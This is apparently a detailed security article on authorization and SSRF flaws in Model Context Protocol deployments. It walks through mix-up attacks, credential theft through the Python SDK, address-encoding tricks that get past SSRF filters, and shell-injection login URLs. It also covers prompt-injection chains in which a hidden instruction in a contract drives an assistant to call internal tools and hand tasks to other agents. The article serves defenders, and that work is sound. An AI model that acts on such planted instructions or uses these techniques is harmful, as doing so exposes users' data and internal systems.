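Open registration doesn't give an attacker access by itself, because a user still has to approve the client. It becomes much more dangerous when the consent page hides where the code will go. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many servers had both flaws, but their counts set a minimum. If 114 of 119 servers accept any redirect address and 72 hide it, at least 67 do both:

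114 + 72 − 119 = 67

Of the 28 servers with loose redirect checks, 15 accepted an entirely different domain. The other 13 accepted smaller changes, such as a path that didn't exist or an IP address written as a single decimal number.

The percentages don't apply to OAuth servers in general. Zhou and colleagues chose the 119 servers because they allow dynamic registration, which most of the 2,428 OAuth servers didn't advertise. A server without open registration can't have the most common flaw in the table. Excluding the 316 servers behind strict access controls may also have removed some of the more careful operators. The rates are better evidence about MCP servers that offer open registration on the public internet, though even there, servers missing from the two search engines may differ.

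Zhou and colleagues cite *OAuch*, a 2022 study of ordinary login services by Philippaerts, Preuveneers and Joosen, in which a PKCE downgrade succeeded against 43 percent of the providers that supported PKCE. The rate for MCP servers was higher, at 68.1 percent, but the two studies chose their samples differently.

The researchers reported the confirmed flaws to the operators and obtained nine CVE numbers. Seven concern open registration, including one that let an attacker take over a user's session on a server that coding assistants use to query an application's error reports. The other two are for the customer database and the workspace server.

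Zhou and colleagues attribute much of this to how quickly MCP changed. It went from no authentication rules to a full OAuth framework in about a year, and many developers appear to have implemented only what they needed to connect. They recommend that servers limit which redirect addresses clients can register, reject any login request without an `S256` challenge, always show the redirect address, and replace dynamic registration with metadata documents.

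### The mix-up attack

None of those measures protects Ana if her real assistant contacts a fake authorization server. In a mix-up attack, the assistant receives a code from her real authorization server and sends it to the attacker's server.

In *Mix Up Attacks in MCP*, Emily Lauber, a Microsoft product manager who led the MCP working group on the problem, writes that a mix-up attack requires a client to deal with several authorization servers and use the same redirect address for all of them. The risk has been known in OAuth since 2016, but it matters more in MCP because each server the user adds specifies which authorization server the client should use, whereas a website's developers usually choose its login providers in advance.

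Suppose Ana adds a translation MCP server that an attacker runs. The server's metadata lists `https://login.attacker.example` as its authorization server. Ana's company uses `https://login.example.com` to control access to her document server. Her assistant uses a client ID metadata document, so its client ID is the same at every authorization server.

1. The assistant fetches the attacker's authorization server metadata. The file gives `https://login.attacker.example` as its issuer, which matches the address it came from, so the assistant accepts the file and records that issuer.
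2. The assistant creates a PKCE verifier and a `state` value, and opens Ana's browser at the attacker's login page.
3. The attacker's page immediately redirects the browser to `login.example.com`. It copies the client ID, redirect address, `state` and PKCE challenge, but changes the `resource` parameter to the document server and the scope to `files:read`.
4. Ana sees her company's real login page with the real name of her assistant, and approves.
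5. The company's login system sends the code and `state` to the assistant's redirect address.
6. The assistant is waiting for a code from the attacker's authorization server, so it sends this code and the verifier to the attacker's token address.
7. The attacker redeems them at `login.example.com` and receives an access token for Ana's documents.

The attacker can then return a token to the assistant so that the login appears to succeed. Ana's only clue is that the consent page asked for access to her files when she was connecting a translation service.

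The attacker doesn't have to run the MCP server. In Lauber's example, a server for feeding pets lists two login services. The attacker has set up one of them under the name "Gu1nea P1g", with a 1 in place of each i, and the user picks it by mistake.

#### Why the other protections fail

The redirect address is correct because the code really does go to Ana's assistant. The `state` value matches because the attacker copied it.

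PKCE ensures that only the client that started the login can redeem the code. Here that client is the assistant, and it sends the verifier to the attacker in its token request.

The `resource` parameter doesn't stop this attack, for a similar reason. The assistant correctly asked for a token for the translation server, but that request went only to the attacker's authorization server. The attacker wrote the request that reached the company's login system and named the document server in it. The resulting token has the right audience, so the document server accepts it.

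MCP requires clients to keep separate credentials for each issuer, which prevents a client from sending one server's client secret to another. This doesn't protect Ana's authorization code, because her desktop assistant has no client secret and an attacker can redeem the code without one.

### Comparing the issuer

The July 2026 revision adds a check between steps 5 and 6. The company's login system includes its own issuer in the address that returns the browser to the assistant:

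```
http://127.0.0.1:3000/callback
  ?code=CODE
  &state=STATE
  &iss=https%3A%2F%2Flogin.example.com
```

The assistant compares `https://login.example.com` with the issuer it recorded in step 1, `https://login.attacker.example`. They differ, so it discards the response before sending the code anywhere. The attacker can't change the value because the browser goes straight from the company's login system to the assistant.

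Model Context Protocol requires the two strings to match exactly, including capitalization and any trailing slash. The check also covers error responses, and after a mismatch the client must not show the error text to the user.

An authorization server that sends its issuer must announce this in its metadata. The client's action depends on that announcement and on the response:

| Metadata announces an issuer | Response contains an issuer | Client's action |
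|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Compare it with the recorded issuer |
| Yes | No | Reject the response |
| No | Yes | Compare it with the recorded issuer |
| No | No | Proceed |

The metadata in the first column comes from the server the client selected, which in a mix-up attack is the attacker's. The attacker can leave out the announcement, so only the last two rows matter. If the company's login system sends its issuer, the client compares the two values and stops. If it doesn't, the client proceeds and the attack succeeds, even though the client has followed every rule in the table.

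Ana's protection therefore depends on whether her company's login system sends the issuer value. The specification only recommends this, because not every authorization server supports it. A client that rejected all responses without an issuer would prevent users from logging in through those servers. Duende Software (2026) notes that its IdentityServer already sends the issuer by default.

The third row departs slightly from RFC 9207, the standard that defines the check. The standard recommends that clients discard a response containing an issuer if the server has not announced support. Lauber (2026), in *Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses*, explains that operators often start sending the value before they update their metadata, so discarding these responses would break legitimate logins. Comparing the value with the expected issuer is just as safe, because the client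 still rejects a mismatch.

#### A separate redirect address for each server

Another OAuth defence is to use a different redirect address for each authorization server. If the assistant expected the attacker's response at `/callback/translation` and a code arrived at `/callback/company`, it would detect the mismatch. The attacker couldn't ask the company's login system to send the code to `/callback/translation`, because the assistant had not registered that address there.

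MCP didn't adopt this as its general solution. A metadata document is a fixed file, so it can't list an address for every authorization server the client might meet. Dynamic registration could support separate addresses, but Lauber thinks its other drawbacks are too serious for a security property to depend on it.

Separate addresses do work with pre-registration. A company whose login system can't send its issuer could register the assistant in advance with an address that the assistant uses nowhere else. The company would also have to refuse clients that identify themselves by the other two methods. Otherwise, the attacker could use a different client ID that allows the shared address.

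Adopting the issuer check can also cause failures. The browser returns to the application that uses the MCP library, and the application has to pass the issuer to the library along with the authorization code. If the authorization server announces an issuer and the application doesn't pass it on, the updated library will reject a legitimate login. Lauber expects library makers to add the issuer as an optional argument so that existing code still compiles.

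### The credential flaw in the official Python library

The comparison protects Ana only if the client recorded the right issuer. Suppose a hostile MCP server names `https://attacker.example` as its authorization server and serves this metadata file there:

```
{
  "issuer": "https://login.example.com",
  "authorization_endpoint": "https://login.example.com/authorize",
  "token_endpoint": "https://attacker.example/token",
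  "code_challenge_methods_supported": ["S256"]
}
```

The file came from `attacker.example` but names the company's issuer, so the specification requires clients to reject it. A client that skips this check records the company's issuer and opens Ana's real login page. The issuer in the response matches the recorded one, and the client then sends the code and verifier to the attacker's token address.

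The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) describes this weakness in the official MCP library for Python. The maintainers published it as advisory GHSA-qx49-fqc8-xw99 after the security company Cycode reported it. Affected versions did not always check the details of the login service that an MCP server pointed them to. A hostile server could name the attacker's own login service or use the method above to combine a genuine login page with an attacker's token address.

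Cycode completed the attack in a test by exchanging the stolen credentials for a token at the real login service. The token had all the permissions the user had granted to the application. If the application also had a client secret, the attacker received that too and could use it until somebody replaced it.

| Release line | Affected versions | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| 1.x | 1.9.1 to 1.29.1 | 1.30.0 |
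| 2.x | 2.0.0 to 2.1.1 | 2.2.0 |

The flaw affected programs that used the library as an MCP client over HTTP with one of its built-in OAuth components. It did not affect MCP servers built with the library, local clients that used stdio, or clients that attached their own tokens.

The advisory rates the flaw at 6.5 out of 10 when a person has to start the login, and at 7.5 for two components that run without a person. Suppose Ana's company has a program that files contracts overnight, using its own client ID and secret. If someone connects it to a hostile MCP server, it can hand over the secret without showing a login page that someone might question.

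*MCP Python SDK 1.29.0* (2026), a compatibility page from the API management company Zuplo, reported on 31 July that this version did not validate issuers. It also reported that the 2.x line had added some issuer handling, which could have led developers to assume that 2.x was safe. However, the advisory lists versions 2.0.0 to 2.1.1 as vulnerable too.

#### The setting that two components still need

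Upgrading does not fully protect the two components that run without a user, `ClientCredentialsOAuthProvider` and `PrivateKeyJWTOAuthProvider`. The developer must also set `issuer=` to the address of the authorization server that issued the credentials, such as `https://login.example.com`. Otherwise, the components still use whatever authorization server the MCP server names, probably because the developer supplies the credentials directly and the library has no record of where they came from.

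This step is easy to miss because version 1.30.0 issues a type of warning that Python hides by default. An older component, `RFC7523OAuthClientProvider`, has no `issuer=` option, so its users must switch to one of the other two.

The Hacker News also advises developers to clear stored client registrations once after upgrading, because older records don't identify the login service they belong to. If a client may have connected to an untrusted server, its operator should replace the client's secret and revoke its tokens. Anyone who can't upgrade should connect only to trusted MCP servers.

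#### The March report

Six months before the advisory, the penetration tester Felix Billières described the same weakness in *MCP OAuth Metadata Bypass*, published under the alias Elliot Belt. He had reported the weakness to Anthropic's vulnerability programme, which confirmed that the attack was viable but closed the report as a duplicate of a known issue. No fix was available when he published.

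Belt's demonstration didn't go as far as Cycode's. His client used the library's own functions to send a code, verifier and client secret to a server he controlled, but he didn't redeem them at a real login service. The client ID and secret came from his own registration address, so a real login service would not have recognised them. An attacker would have to give the client an ID that the login service recognises, perhaps by registering one there beforehand.

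He proposed three fixes, and his own demonstration is a useful test of them. The first is the missing comparison between the issuer and the address of the metadata file. It would reject the file shown above, but not the one in Belt's demonstration, which correctly gave his own server as the issuer. An attacker who does this is back to an ordinary mix-up attack:

| Issuer in the attacker's metadata | Check on the metadata file | Check on the login response |
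|---|---|---|
| The company's login system | Rejects the file | Would pass, because the issuers match |
| The attacker's server | Passes | Rejects the response if the company's system sends its issuer |

Clients need both checks, since each covers a case that the other misses.

Belt's second fix requires all the addresses in a metadata file to share the issuer's host. This would reject some legitimate services, such as Google, which uses `accounts.google.com` for its login page and `oauth2.googleapis.com` for its tokens. An attacker could also get around the rule by listing a login page on their own host and redirecting the browser from there, as in step 3 of the mix-up attack.

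His third fix, mandatory issuer validation under RFC 9207, is close to what MCP adopted in July. It would stop the attack he demonstrated only when the real login service sends its issuer.

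## Server-side request forgery and unsafe addresses

In the Python library flaw that The Hacker News described, a hostile MCP server supplied the attacker's address, and the client sent credentials there. The server could instead carry out server-side request forgery (SSRF) by supplying an address on a private network that the attacker can't reach, so that the client sends a request to it.

SSRF is a confused deputy problem in which a program's authority comes from its position on a network. Many internal services require no password because their operators assume that only trusted machines can connect. A program on one of those machines has ambient authority over these services, and whoever chooses the addresses it contacts can use that authority.

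### Why attackers want internal addresses

The most valuable target is often the cloud metadata service. Suppose the document server runs on a machine rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS) and needs a key to reach the operator's database. So that nobody has to store the key in a file, AWS supplies it through a small web service at 169.254.169.254, an address that works only from the machine itself. A request to this address returns the name of the role that the operator has given the machine:

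`http://169.254.169.254/latest/meta-data/iam/security-credentials/`

Adding the role's name to the end of the address returns a temporary key with that role's permissions. An attacker who can make the document server send both requests and pass back the replies gets the key, which may give access to every customer's files as well as Ana's.

AWS has two versions of this service. The older one, IMDSv1, answers any plain request. The newer one requires the program to get a session token with a different type of request and then send the token in a header. An attacker who controls only the request's address can't do this. The security blog Elusive Thoughts (2026) recommends blocking IMDSv1 in every cloud account that hosts MCP servers.

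A later draft of the Model Context Protocol security guidance lists other targets, including administration pages on a company's network and databases such as Redis that listen only on the machine itself. Some of these services act on the requests they receive, so an attacker can do damage without seeing the reply. Even when the program returns only an error, the error's wording or the time it takes to arrive can reveal which internal addresses have a service running.

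### Programs that fetch addresses for strangers

#### A client that follows login metadata

Suppose Ana uses a web version of her assistant, whose MCP client runs on the maker's servers. She adds a hostile MCP server, which answers the first request like this:

```
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
  resource_metadata="http://169.254.169.254/latest/meta-data/"
```

The client expects a metadata file at that address and requests it from inside the maker's cloud account. The reply isn't a valid metadata file, so the client reports an error. If it sends the error details to the hostile server, they may include part of the reply.

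The server has several places to put a harmful address:

| Address | What the client does with it |
|---|---|
| `resource_metadata` in the 401 reply | Fetches the MCP server's metadata file |
| `authorization_servers` in that file | Fetches the authorization server's metadata file |
| `token_endpoint` in the second file | Sends a POST request with the authorization code |
| `authorization_endpoint` in the second file | Opens it in the user's browser |

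The token address is the most useful for changing things, because many internal services treat a POST request as an instruction to act.

Belt's *MCP SSRF via OAuth PRM Discovery* describes the first row of the table as a flaw in real clients. His *MCP Security Research* series reports that the official Python and TypeScript libraries fetched whatever address the 401 reply contained, without comparing it with the MCP server's own. The flaw also affected Claude Desktop and Claude Code, which run on the user's computer, so on Ana's laptop the request could reach her home router or, if she was connected to it, her company's internal network. Belt classes the flaw as blind, meaning the attacker doesn't see the replies. Anthropic closed his report as a duplicate.

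#### An authorization server that fetches a client's metadata document

Because an authorization server fetches a client's metadata document from the address in its ID, an attacker can start a login at Ana's company with this client ID:

`https://admin.corp.example/users/export`

The company's login system then requests that page from inside the company network. The later draft gives private administration pages as its example of what an attacker could reach this way.

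A client ID must be an https address, so an attacker can't directly use the AWS metadata service's address, `http://169.254.169.254/`. But the ID can point to the attacker's own website, which can redirect the login system to that address. The login system needs only one small file, so it can refuse all redirects with little downside.

#### An MCP server with a tool that fetches

Suppose the document server has a tool that imports a file from a web address into Ana's folder. A supplier could hide an instruction in a contract that tells the assistant to import the metadata service's page. The server would save its own cloud key in Ana's folder, where the model could read it and pass it on.

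The attacker doesn't need a model, though. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities* points out that an MCP server is a web API that accepts requests from any client able to send them. Anyone with an account at the document server could call the import tool directly. In a case described by the security company CloudSEK, the MCP server let anyone list and call its tools without an account, and its audio download tool accepted any address.

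Fetching tools are useful to attackers because they are designed to return what they fetch. *Laravel AI SDK and Laravel MCP Security Fixes* (Barnes, 2026) describes a similar flaw in a library for adding AI features to websites. The library let a chat user attach a file by giving its address. The website's server fetched the file without checking the address and passed it to the model, so the model's answer could include the contents of an internal page.

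The SSRF section of the later draft covers clients and authorization servers but not the tools of MCP servers, so MCP server developers have to rely on general web security practice.

### Building a safe fetch

A safe fetch has five steps, shown here in simplified form:

```
safe_fetch(url, hops_left):
    parts = parse(url)
    if parts.scheme is not "https": refuse
    addresses = resolve(parts.host)
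    if addresses is empty or any of them is blocked: refuse
    reply = connect(addresses[0], parts)
    if reply is a redirect:
        if hops_left is 0: refuse
        return safe_fetch(reply.location, hops_left - 1)
    return reply
```

#### Parse the address

The program should split the address into its parts with a standard parser before making any decision, because comparing raw text is unreliable. Corgea's *@utcp/http* describes a library for UTCP, another protocol for calling tools, that checked whether an address began with `http://localhost`. The address `http://localhost.evil.com` passes that check but belongs to a different website. The library's Python counterpart had the same flaw, which GitLab rates at 4.7 out of 10.

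Text before an `@` sign causes similar confusion. In `https://docs.example.com@10.0.0.5/`, the host is 10.0.0.5, and `docs.example.com` is only a username.

#### Require HTTPS

This step blocks requests to the AWS metadata service, which uses plain HTTP, and to `file:` addresses, which some libraries treat as local files. The later draft recommends that clients refuse plain HTTP for all login addresses, except when developers are testing on their own machines.

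HTTPS also makes it harder to disguise an internal machine as a public website. Before sending a request, a program checks that the other machine has a certificate for the name in the address. An internal database can't present a certificate for `files.attacker.example`, so the connection fails. The check doesn't protect an internal service that has a valid certificate for its own name, such as `https://wiki.corp.example/`.

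A tool that imports files for users may have to accept plain HTTP because some public sites still use it. The repaired Laravel library accepts plain HTTP and therefore depends on the remaining steps.

#### Check every address the name resolves to

Computers find a website by looking up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS), which returns one or more numeric addresses. The program has to check all of them, since an attacker can list a public address first and a private one second.

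It should refuse these ranges:

| Range | Use |
|---|---|
| `10.0.0.0/8`, `172.16.0.0/12`, `192.168.0.0/16`, `fc00::/7` | Private networks |
| `127.0.0.0/8`, `::1`, `0.0.0.0` | The machine itself |
| `169.254.0.0/16`, `fe80::/10` | The local network link, including cloud metadata |
| `100.64.0.0/10` | Networks shared by an internet provider's customers |

People often forget to block 0.0.0.0. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2025) explains that it reaches the local machine on macOS and Linux, even where browsers and security programs block `localhost` and 127.0.0.1.

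An attacker can also write a blocked address in an unusual form. All of these can mean 169.254.169.254:

- `2852039166`, the whole address as one decimal number
- `0xA9FEA9FE`, the same number in hexadecimal
- `0251.0376.0251.0376`, with each part in octal
- `::ffff:169.254.169.254`, the IPv4 address inside an IPv6 one
- `64:ff9b::a9fe:a9fe`, a form that some networks translate back to IPv4

A filter that searches the text for "169.254" misses four of the five forms. The program should convert the address to a number with the same function it uses to connect, then check that number. This handles the first three forms, but for the two IPv6 forms the program must also extract the IPv4 address and check it. The later draft advises developers not to write this code themselves, because custom parsers often miss these cases.

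#### Connect to the checked address

Suppose a program checks the name and then gives the original web address to an ordinary HTTP library, which looks up the name again. An attacker who controls the name's DNS records can change the answer between the two lookups:

1. The program looks up `files.attacker.example` and receives the public address 203.0.113.10, with a note that the answer is valid for zero seconds.
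2. The check passes.
3. The library looks up the name again and receives 10.0.0.5.
4. The library connects to an internal machine.

This is DNS rebinding. The remedy, called pinning, is to look up the name once and connect to the address that passed the check, while still using the original name to validate the certificate. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, would require servers to check the address when connecting, not when parsing.

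#### Repeat for each redirect

A public website can redirect a request to a private address, and many HTTP libraries follow redirects automatically. The program must turn off automatic redirects and put each new address through all the steps. Syed's draft recommends not following any redirects by default.

GCVE describes a failure of the last two steps in PraisonAI, a framework for building agents. PraisonAI checked addresses but didn't pin them. In a test, its web crawler accepted a public address, followed a redirect to an internal test server and returned that server's page. The flaw is harder to fix because the crawler used a full web browser, which opens its own connections. GCVE suggests restricting the browser to the checked address or allowing only listed destinations.

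The table shows which step stops each trick:

| Address supplied | Trick | Step that stops it |
|---|---|---|
| `http://localhost.attacker.example/` | Looks like an exempt local address | Parsing, then requiring HTTPS |
| `http://169.254.169.254/` | None | Requiring HTTPS |
| `https://167772165/` | 10.0.0.5 as one number | Checking the resolved address |
| `https://[::ffff:10.0.0.5]/` | IPv4 inside IPv6 | Checking the resolved address |
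| `https://files.attacker.example/` | The DNS answer changes after the check | Connecting to the checked address |
| `https://files.attacker.example/a` | Redirects to an internal page | Repeating the steps for the redirect |

Syed has also written a scanner, mcp-safeguard, that tests a running server for SSRF. It asks the server to fetch a harmless page, a page that redirects to a restricted address, and the metadata service. None of these requests tests for DNS rebinding, so a server could pass and still be vulnerable to it. Syed has tried the scanner only on servers built for testing.

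### Five fixes by unrelated teams

By October 2026, five organisations had fixed SSRF flaws in their MCP servers, according to *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026): Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, France's digital directorate (DINUM) and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher who also wrote the draft on MCP security considerations, had reported all five flaws.

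Google's flaw was in MCP Toolbox for Databases. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-14540* explains that the toolbox's HTTP client had no rule for redirects and didn't check an address before contacting it. An attacker controlled only the path, the part of an address after the host name, but a crafted path could trigger a redirect or change the destination. Google added lists of allowed and blocked address ranges and a guard against DNS rebinding. The flaw scores 8.0 on the current severity scale but 6.1 on the previous one, partly because the older rating assumes a user must act first.

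JPMorgan's documentation server had two tools that fetched pages. One compared the domain with a list of approved sites, and the other fetched any address it received. JPMorgan had copied the component from an AWS project that never fetched addresses supplied by callers, so the flaw appeared only after the copy. GitLab reports the same inconsistency in PraisonAI, where one file tool resolved each hostname and checked every resulting address, while other tools did not. A shared fetch function would avoid this because new tools would get the checks automatically.

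Weaviate restricted a setting in its Google module to Google's own hosts. DINUM's server for the French open-data platform fetched addresses supplied by data providers. Checking tool-call arguments would not have been enough there, because a harmful address could arrive in the data.

According to Syed, five MCP servers run by the US federal government still had open findings in October, including one for Veterans Affairs claims.

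Syed had argued in May that the problem was structural, and predicted that teams with no shared code or owner would all produce it. Stanciuc reports that he regards the five fixes as confirmation. They show that well-funded teams make the mistake independently, but they can't show how common it is, because one researcher chose where to look and was searching for this flaw. Web developers made the same mistake long before MCP. MCP adds many new tools whose purpose is to fetch things, with a model choosing the address after reading text from strangers.

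### When the checks themselves fail

A server can have checks against SSRF and still be vulnerable, as the most recent case shows. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-141591* (2026), published on 2 December, describes an SSRF flaw in mcp-fetch-server, an MCP server for retrieving web pages. The flaw is in `validateUrl` and `validateResolvedIp`, the two functions meant to prevent such requests. It affects version 1.1.0 and later versions before 1.2.0, which fixes it. The flaw is rated 9.2 out of 10 for severity, and OffSeq found no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

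The code contained two address checks, and a reviewer could have found both without learning whether they worked. Testing the server with the tricks in the table above is a better way to find out.

### Protocol pivoting

Syed also considers what an attacker can do after the first forged request. *Protocol Pivoting*, a preprint from May 2026, describes attackers who gain access through one protocol and use it to reach something only another protocol allows. Many agents use MCP for tools and a second protocol, Agent2Agent (A2A), to hand tasks to other agents. The designers of each protocol assumed that it would operate alone.

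In Ana's case, the chain in Syed's draft might run as follows:

1. Her assistant reads a contract that contains a hidden instruction.
2. The instruction makes the assistant call an MCP tool that contacts an internal service.
3. The assistant passes a task to a purchasing agent through A2A, and that agent trusts the task because it came from Ana's assistant.
4. The purchasing agent negotiates with an outside company in the assistant's name.

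One could object that this is prompt injection under a new name, since the chain starts with an injected instruction and none of the later steps would happen without it. One of the preprint's three scenarios is explicitly a chain of prompt injections across protocols.

The objection doesn't apply to the other two scenarios. In the first, an attacker impersonates one agent to add capabilities to another agent. In the second, an agent gains privileges because A2A carries over trust granted under MCP. Both depend on how the protocols pass on trust and may not need hidden text.

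Calling the whole chain "prompt injection" also suggests that the fix belongs in the model, and David C doubts that a complete fix exists there. An address check at step 2 would work regardless of what led the model to make the call. If step 2 still succeeded, a check at step 3 on what the purchasing agent may do for Ana would limit the damage.

There is little evidence for pivoting. The October fixes concern single MCP servers that fetched unsafe addresses, and Syed's draft leaves movement between protocols for further analysis. For now, the idea of pivoting is more useful as a reminder to trace where a compromised agent's requests can go than as a separate type of flaw.

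### Legitimate servers on private addresses

Blocking private addresses also blocks many legitimate servers. Ana's company might run a payroll MCP server at 10.20.0.5 and its login system at 10.20.0.8 to keep both off the public internet. A client that blocks private addresses couldn't connect to either one.

The company can make exceptions, but should keep them narrow. Allowing only `login.corp.example` on port 443 is enough for Ana to log in, while allowing all of `10.0.0.0/8` would also let a hostile server direct the client to any other machine in that range. The exceptions must come from the company's own settings, never from the MCP server's metadata.

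A client could also accept private addresses only from MCP servers that are themselves on private addresses. This would stop a hostile server on the public internet from sending Ana's assistant to the payroll system, and the company's own servers would work without a list. An attacker who had already broken into an internal server could still misuse the client.

This conflict helps explain why the specification leaves so much to implementers. The later draft requires clients deployed on a server to consider SSRF and adopt appropriate protections, which depend on the network according to the draft. It recommends specific measures, such as HTTPS, blocking certain IP address ranges and checking redirects, but requires none of them. The requirement to consider SSRF doesn't mention desktop clients, although Belt's case involved two programs that run on users' computers.

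Syed's draft is stricter about MCP servers, but it is one person's proposal and was due to expire on 3 December 2026 unless he renewed it.

### Allowlists, egress proxies and network policy

Controls outside the fetching code can catch what it misses.

| Control | Best suited to | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist of hosts | A tool that calls a few known services | Redirects from a listed host, if nobody checks them; tools that don't use the list |
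| Egress proxy | Programs that must fetch arbitrary public pages | Traffic that doesn't go through it; requests to the attacker's own website |
| Network policy | Every program on a machine, whatever its code | Anything the policy permits, because it can't distinguish one tool from another |

An allowlist is the simplest choice for a server that calls one third-party API. The document server only needs to contact the storage provider and the login system, so listing those two is better than keeping a long list of forbidden ranges. An allowlist doesn't work for an MCP client that lets Ana add any server she likes.

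An egress proxy is a separate program that makes outgoing connections for other programs. The later draft suggests Smokescreen, which the payments company Stripe publishes. Because the proxy both looks up the name and makes the connection, it can check the exact address it will use, which closes the gap that DNS rebinding exploits. It also covers tools whose developers forgot to add checks, and it suits browser-based crawlers, whose many connections are hard to check from inside an application. But it protects only programs that send their traffic through it, and some libraries ignore proxy settings.

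Network policy means rules enforced by the operating system, the container or the network. Syed recommends restricting outgoing traffic at this level regardless of the application's own checks. Network policy works well with an egress proxy. The policy allows the MCP server to contact only the proxy, and the proxy blocks unacceptable destinations.

On AWS, the usual firewall rules for a machine, called security groups, don't filter its traffic to the metadata service at 169.254.169.254. The operator has to disable the service, require its newer version or add a rule on the machine itself. Giving the machine a role with few permissions limits the damage if these measures fail. Elusive Thoughts also recommends alerting on any attempt by an MCP server to reach internal addresses, which would reveal attacks that the other controls had stopped without anyone noticing.

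### Addresses that clients open

A client opens the login page in Ana's browser rather than fetching it itself, and the address comes from metadata that a hostile MCP server can control. The danger here is in the text of the address, whichever machine it leads to.

An address that begins with `javascript:` contains code instead of a location. If Ana's web-based assistant passes such an address to the browser's `window.open()` function, the code may run inside the assistant with access to whatever the assistant can read. Some assistants use a local helper program that starts stdio servers on request. The attacker's code could take the token that the assistant uses with this helper and use it to make the helper start any program on Ana's laptop.

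Other clients open the browser by passing the address to a command shell, the program that runs typed commands. Shells give some characters a special meaning. In a double-quoted PowerShell string, for example, anything inside `$(...)` is a command. If a client inserts this address into such a string, Windows opens the calculator as well as the login page:

`https://login.attacker.example/?x=$(calc)`

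An attacker would replace `calc` with something harmful.

The best-known case is CVE-2025-6514, which the security company JFrog disclosed in July 2025. It affected mcp-remote, a small program that lets assistants that support only local servers connect to remote ones. When mcp-remote connected to a hostile server, the server could send a login address that made mcp-remote run commands on the user's computer. On Windows, the attacker could run any command. The user didn't have to log in or approve anything after adding the server. People had downloaded mcp-remote more than 437,000 times. Version 0.1.16 fixed the flaw.

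The later draft requires clients to accept only `http` and `https` login addresses, with `http` limited to the user's own machine during development, and forbids them from opening any address through a shell. Both rules are needed because the calculator address is a valid `https` address, which the first rule would allow, and a `javascript:` address can do harm without a shell.

The draft can be stricter about these addresses than about private ones because a strict rule would break almost nothing. Some companies keep their login systems on private networks, but no legitimate authorization server needs a login address that begins with `javascript:`.

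## Requests carried out for the wrong caller

Ana's document server can check every token's audience, scope and expiry correctly and still send her contracts to a colleague if it stores her authority and applies it to the colleague's request. Her assistant can make a similar mistake when its model follows an instruction that someone else wrote. In both cases the tokens are genuine, but the program uses them to carry out a request that didn't come from Ana.

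### One login, many callers

Suppose the developer of the document server tested it with only one user. When Ana connects, the server sends her to the storage provider, receives a storage token and saves it in `token.json`. Every later tool call reads that file. Her colleague Ben later connects with his own valid token for the document server. The server verifies Ben's token, then uses Ana's token from `token.json` to fetch whatever he requests from her storage account.

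Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, call this caller identity confusion. They collected the code of 6,137 open-source MCP servers, 2,421 in Python and 3,716 in JavaScript or TypeScript. Their analyzer traces the code behind a tool call from its entry point to sensitive operations, such as running a command or contacting an outside service, and looks for an authorization check along the way. Where the code had a check but its effect was unclear, the researchers ran the server locally and called the tool to see whether the check worked.

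They classed 2,846 servers (46.4 percent) as insecure. Adding up their counts for ten categories of server gives three overlapping groups:

| Authorization in the code | Servers |
|---|---|
| No check at all | 1,279 |
| One check, with the result stored and reused for later calls | 242 |
| Checks during calls that rely on state in memory or cover only some cases | 1,639 |

Only the 242 servers in the middle row, about 4 percent of the total, clearly behave like Ana's. The last row probably includes more of them, but it also covers other faults. Even if every server in both rows reused stored authorization, they would make up only 31 percent of the sample, so the study's counts don't support its statement that "most" MCP servers rely on persistent authorization. The overall rate of insecure servers may be slightly low, however, because the total includes 737 servers that the breakdown lists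 as neither secure nor insecure. Of the 5,400 classified servers, 2,554 are listed as secure and the other 53 percent as insecure.

Popular projects did no better. Only 23 of the 66 classified servers with more than 1,000 stars on GitHub were secure.

The study covers code and local tests, not live services, and an attacker must be able to reach a server to exploit it. If Ana's assistant launches a server on her laptop over stdio, nobody else can normally call it, and using one stored credential follows the specification. The same code becomes dangerous when someone hosts it on a network for a whole team. Huang and colleagues give the example of a Slack server that logs in once with a powerful token and uses that token for every call. Anyone who can reach the server can read and post messages as that account, and Slack cannot tell the callers apart.

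Their proposed fix ties the token and the caller's identity to a session during `initialize`, the opening handshake that MCP removed in July 2026. Their sample code also compares a stored client ID with a name that the caller supplies. Ana and Ben use the same assistant, so they may have the same client ID, and anyone could type it in. A safer server looks up the stored credential by the verified user on every call:

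```
claims = verify(request.token)
owner = (claims.iss, claims.sub)
storage_token = storage_tokens.get(owner)
if storage_token is missing:
    ask this user to connect to the storage provider
```

When Ben calls, the server finds no storage token under his name and asks for his own consent.

### The session flaw in the Python library

The official Python library for MCP had a related flaw in how it handled the session IDs that earlier revisions of the protocol used. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3482* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, explains that versions before 1.27.2 looked up a session by its ID alone. The library checked that a request carried a valid token but didn't check that the token belonged to the person who had opened the session.

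Ben could have exploited this as follows:

1. Ana's assistant opens a session with the document server.
2. Ben finds the session ID in a log file that he is allowed to read.
3. He sends a tool call with his own valid token and Ana's session ID.
4. The library accepts his token, finds Ana's session and handles his message there.

Streamable HTTP sends the reply to Ben. The older SSE transport, which keeps a stream open to each client, sends it to Ana's assistant, so Ben can act in her session but can't read the result.

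OSV's *CVE-2026-52869* (2026) gives 15 July as the date of the public record and rates the flaw 7.1 out of 10. The session IDs are long random values, so an attacker has to obtain one from a log or the network. The flaw affected servers that used sessions over HTTP and checked tokens with the library's built-in component. The advisory did not cover servers without authentication because they had no separation between users to break.

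Version 1.27.2 records the client ID of whoever opens a session, along with the token's issuer and subject if the server supplies them. According to SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-52869*, a request from anyone else gets the same 404 reply as one with an unknown session ID, so an attacker doesn't learn that the session exists.

Upgrading may not be enough for a web-based assistant, which uses one client ID for all its users. If the document server doesn't pass the token's subject to the library, Ana and Ben still look like the same caller. The advisory tells operators of such services to fill in the subject, and tells those with their own login code to write an equivalent check.

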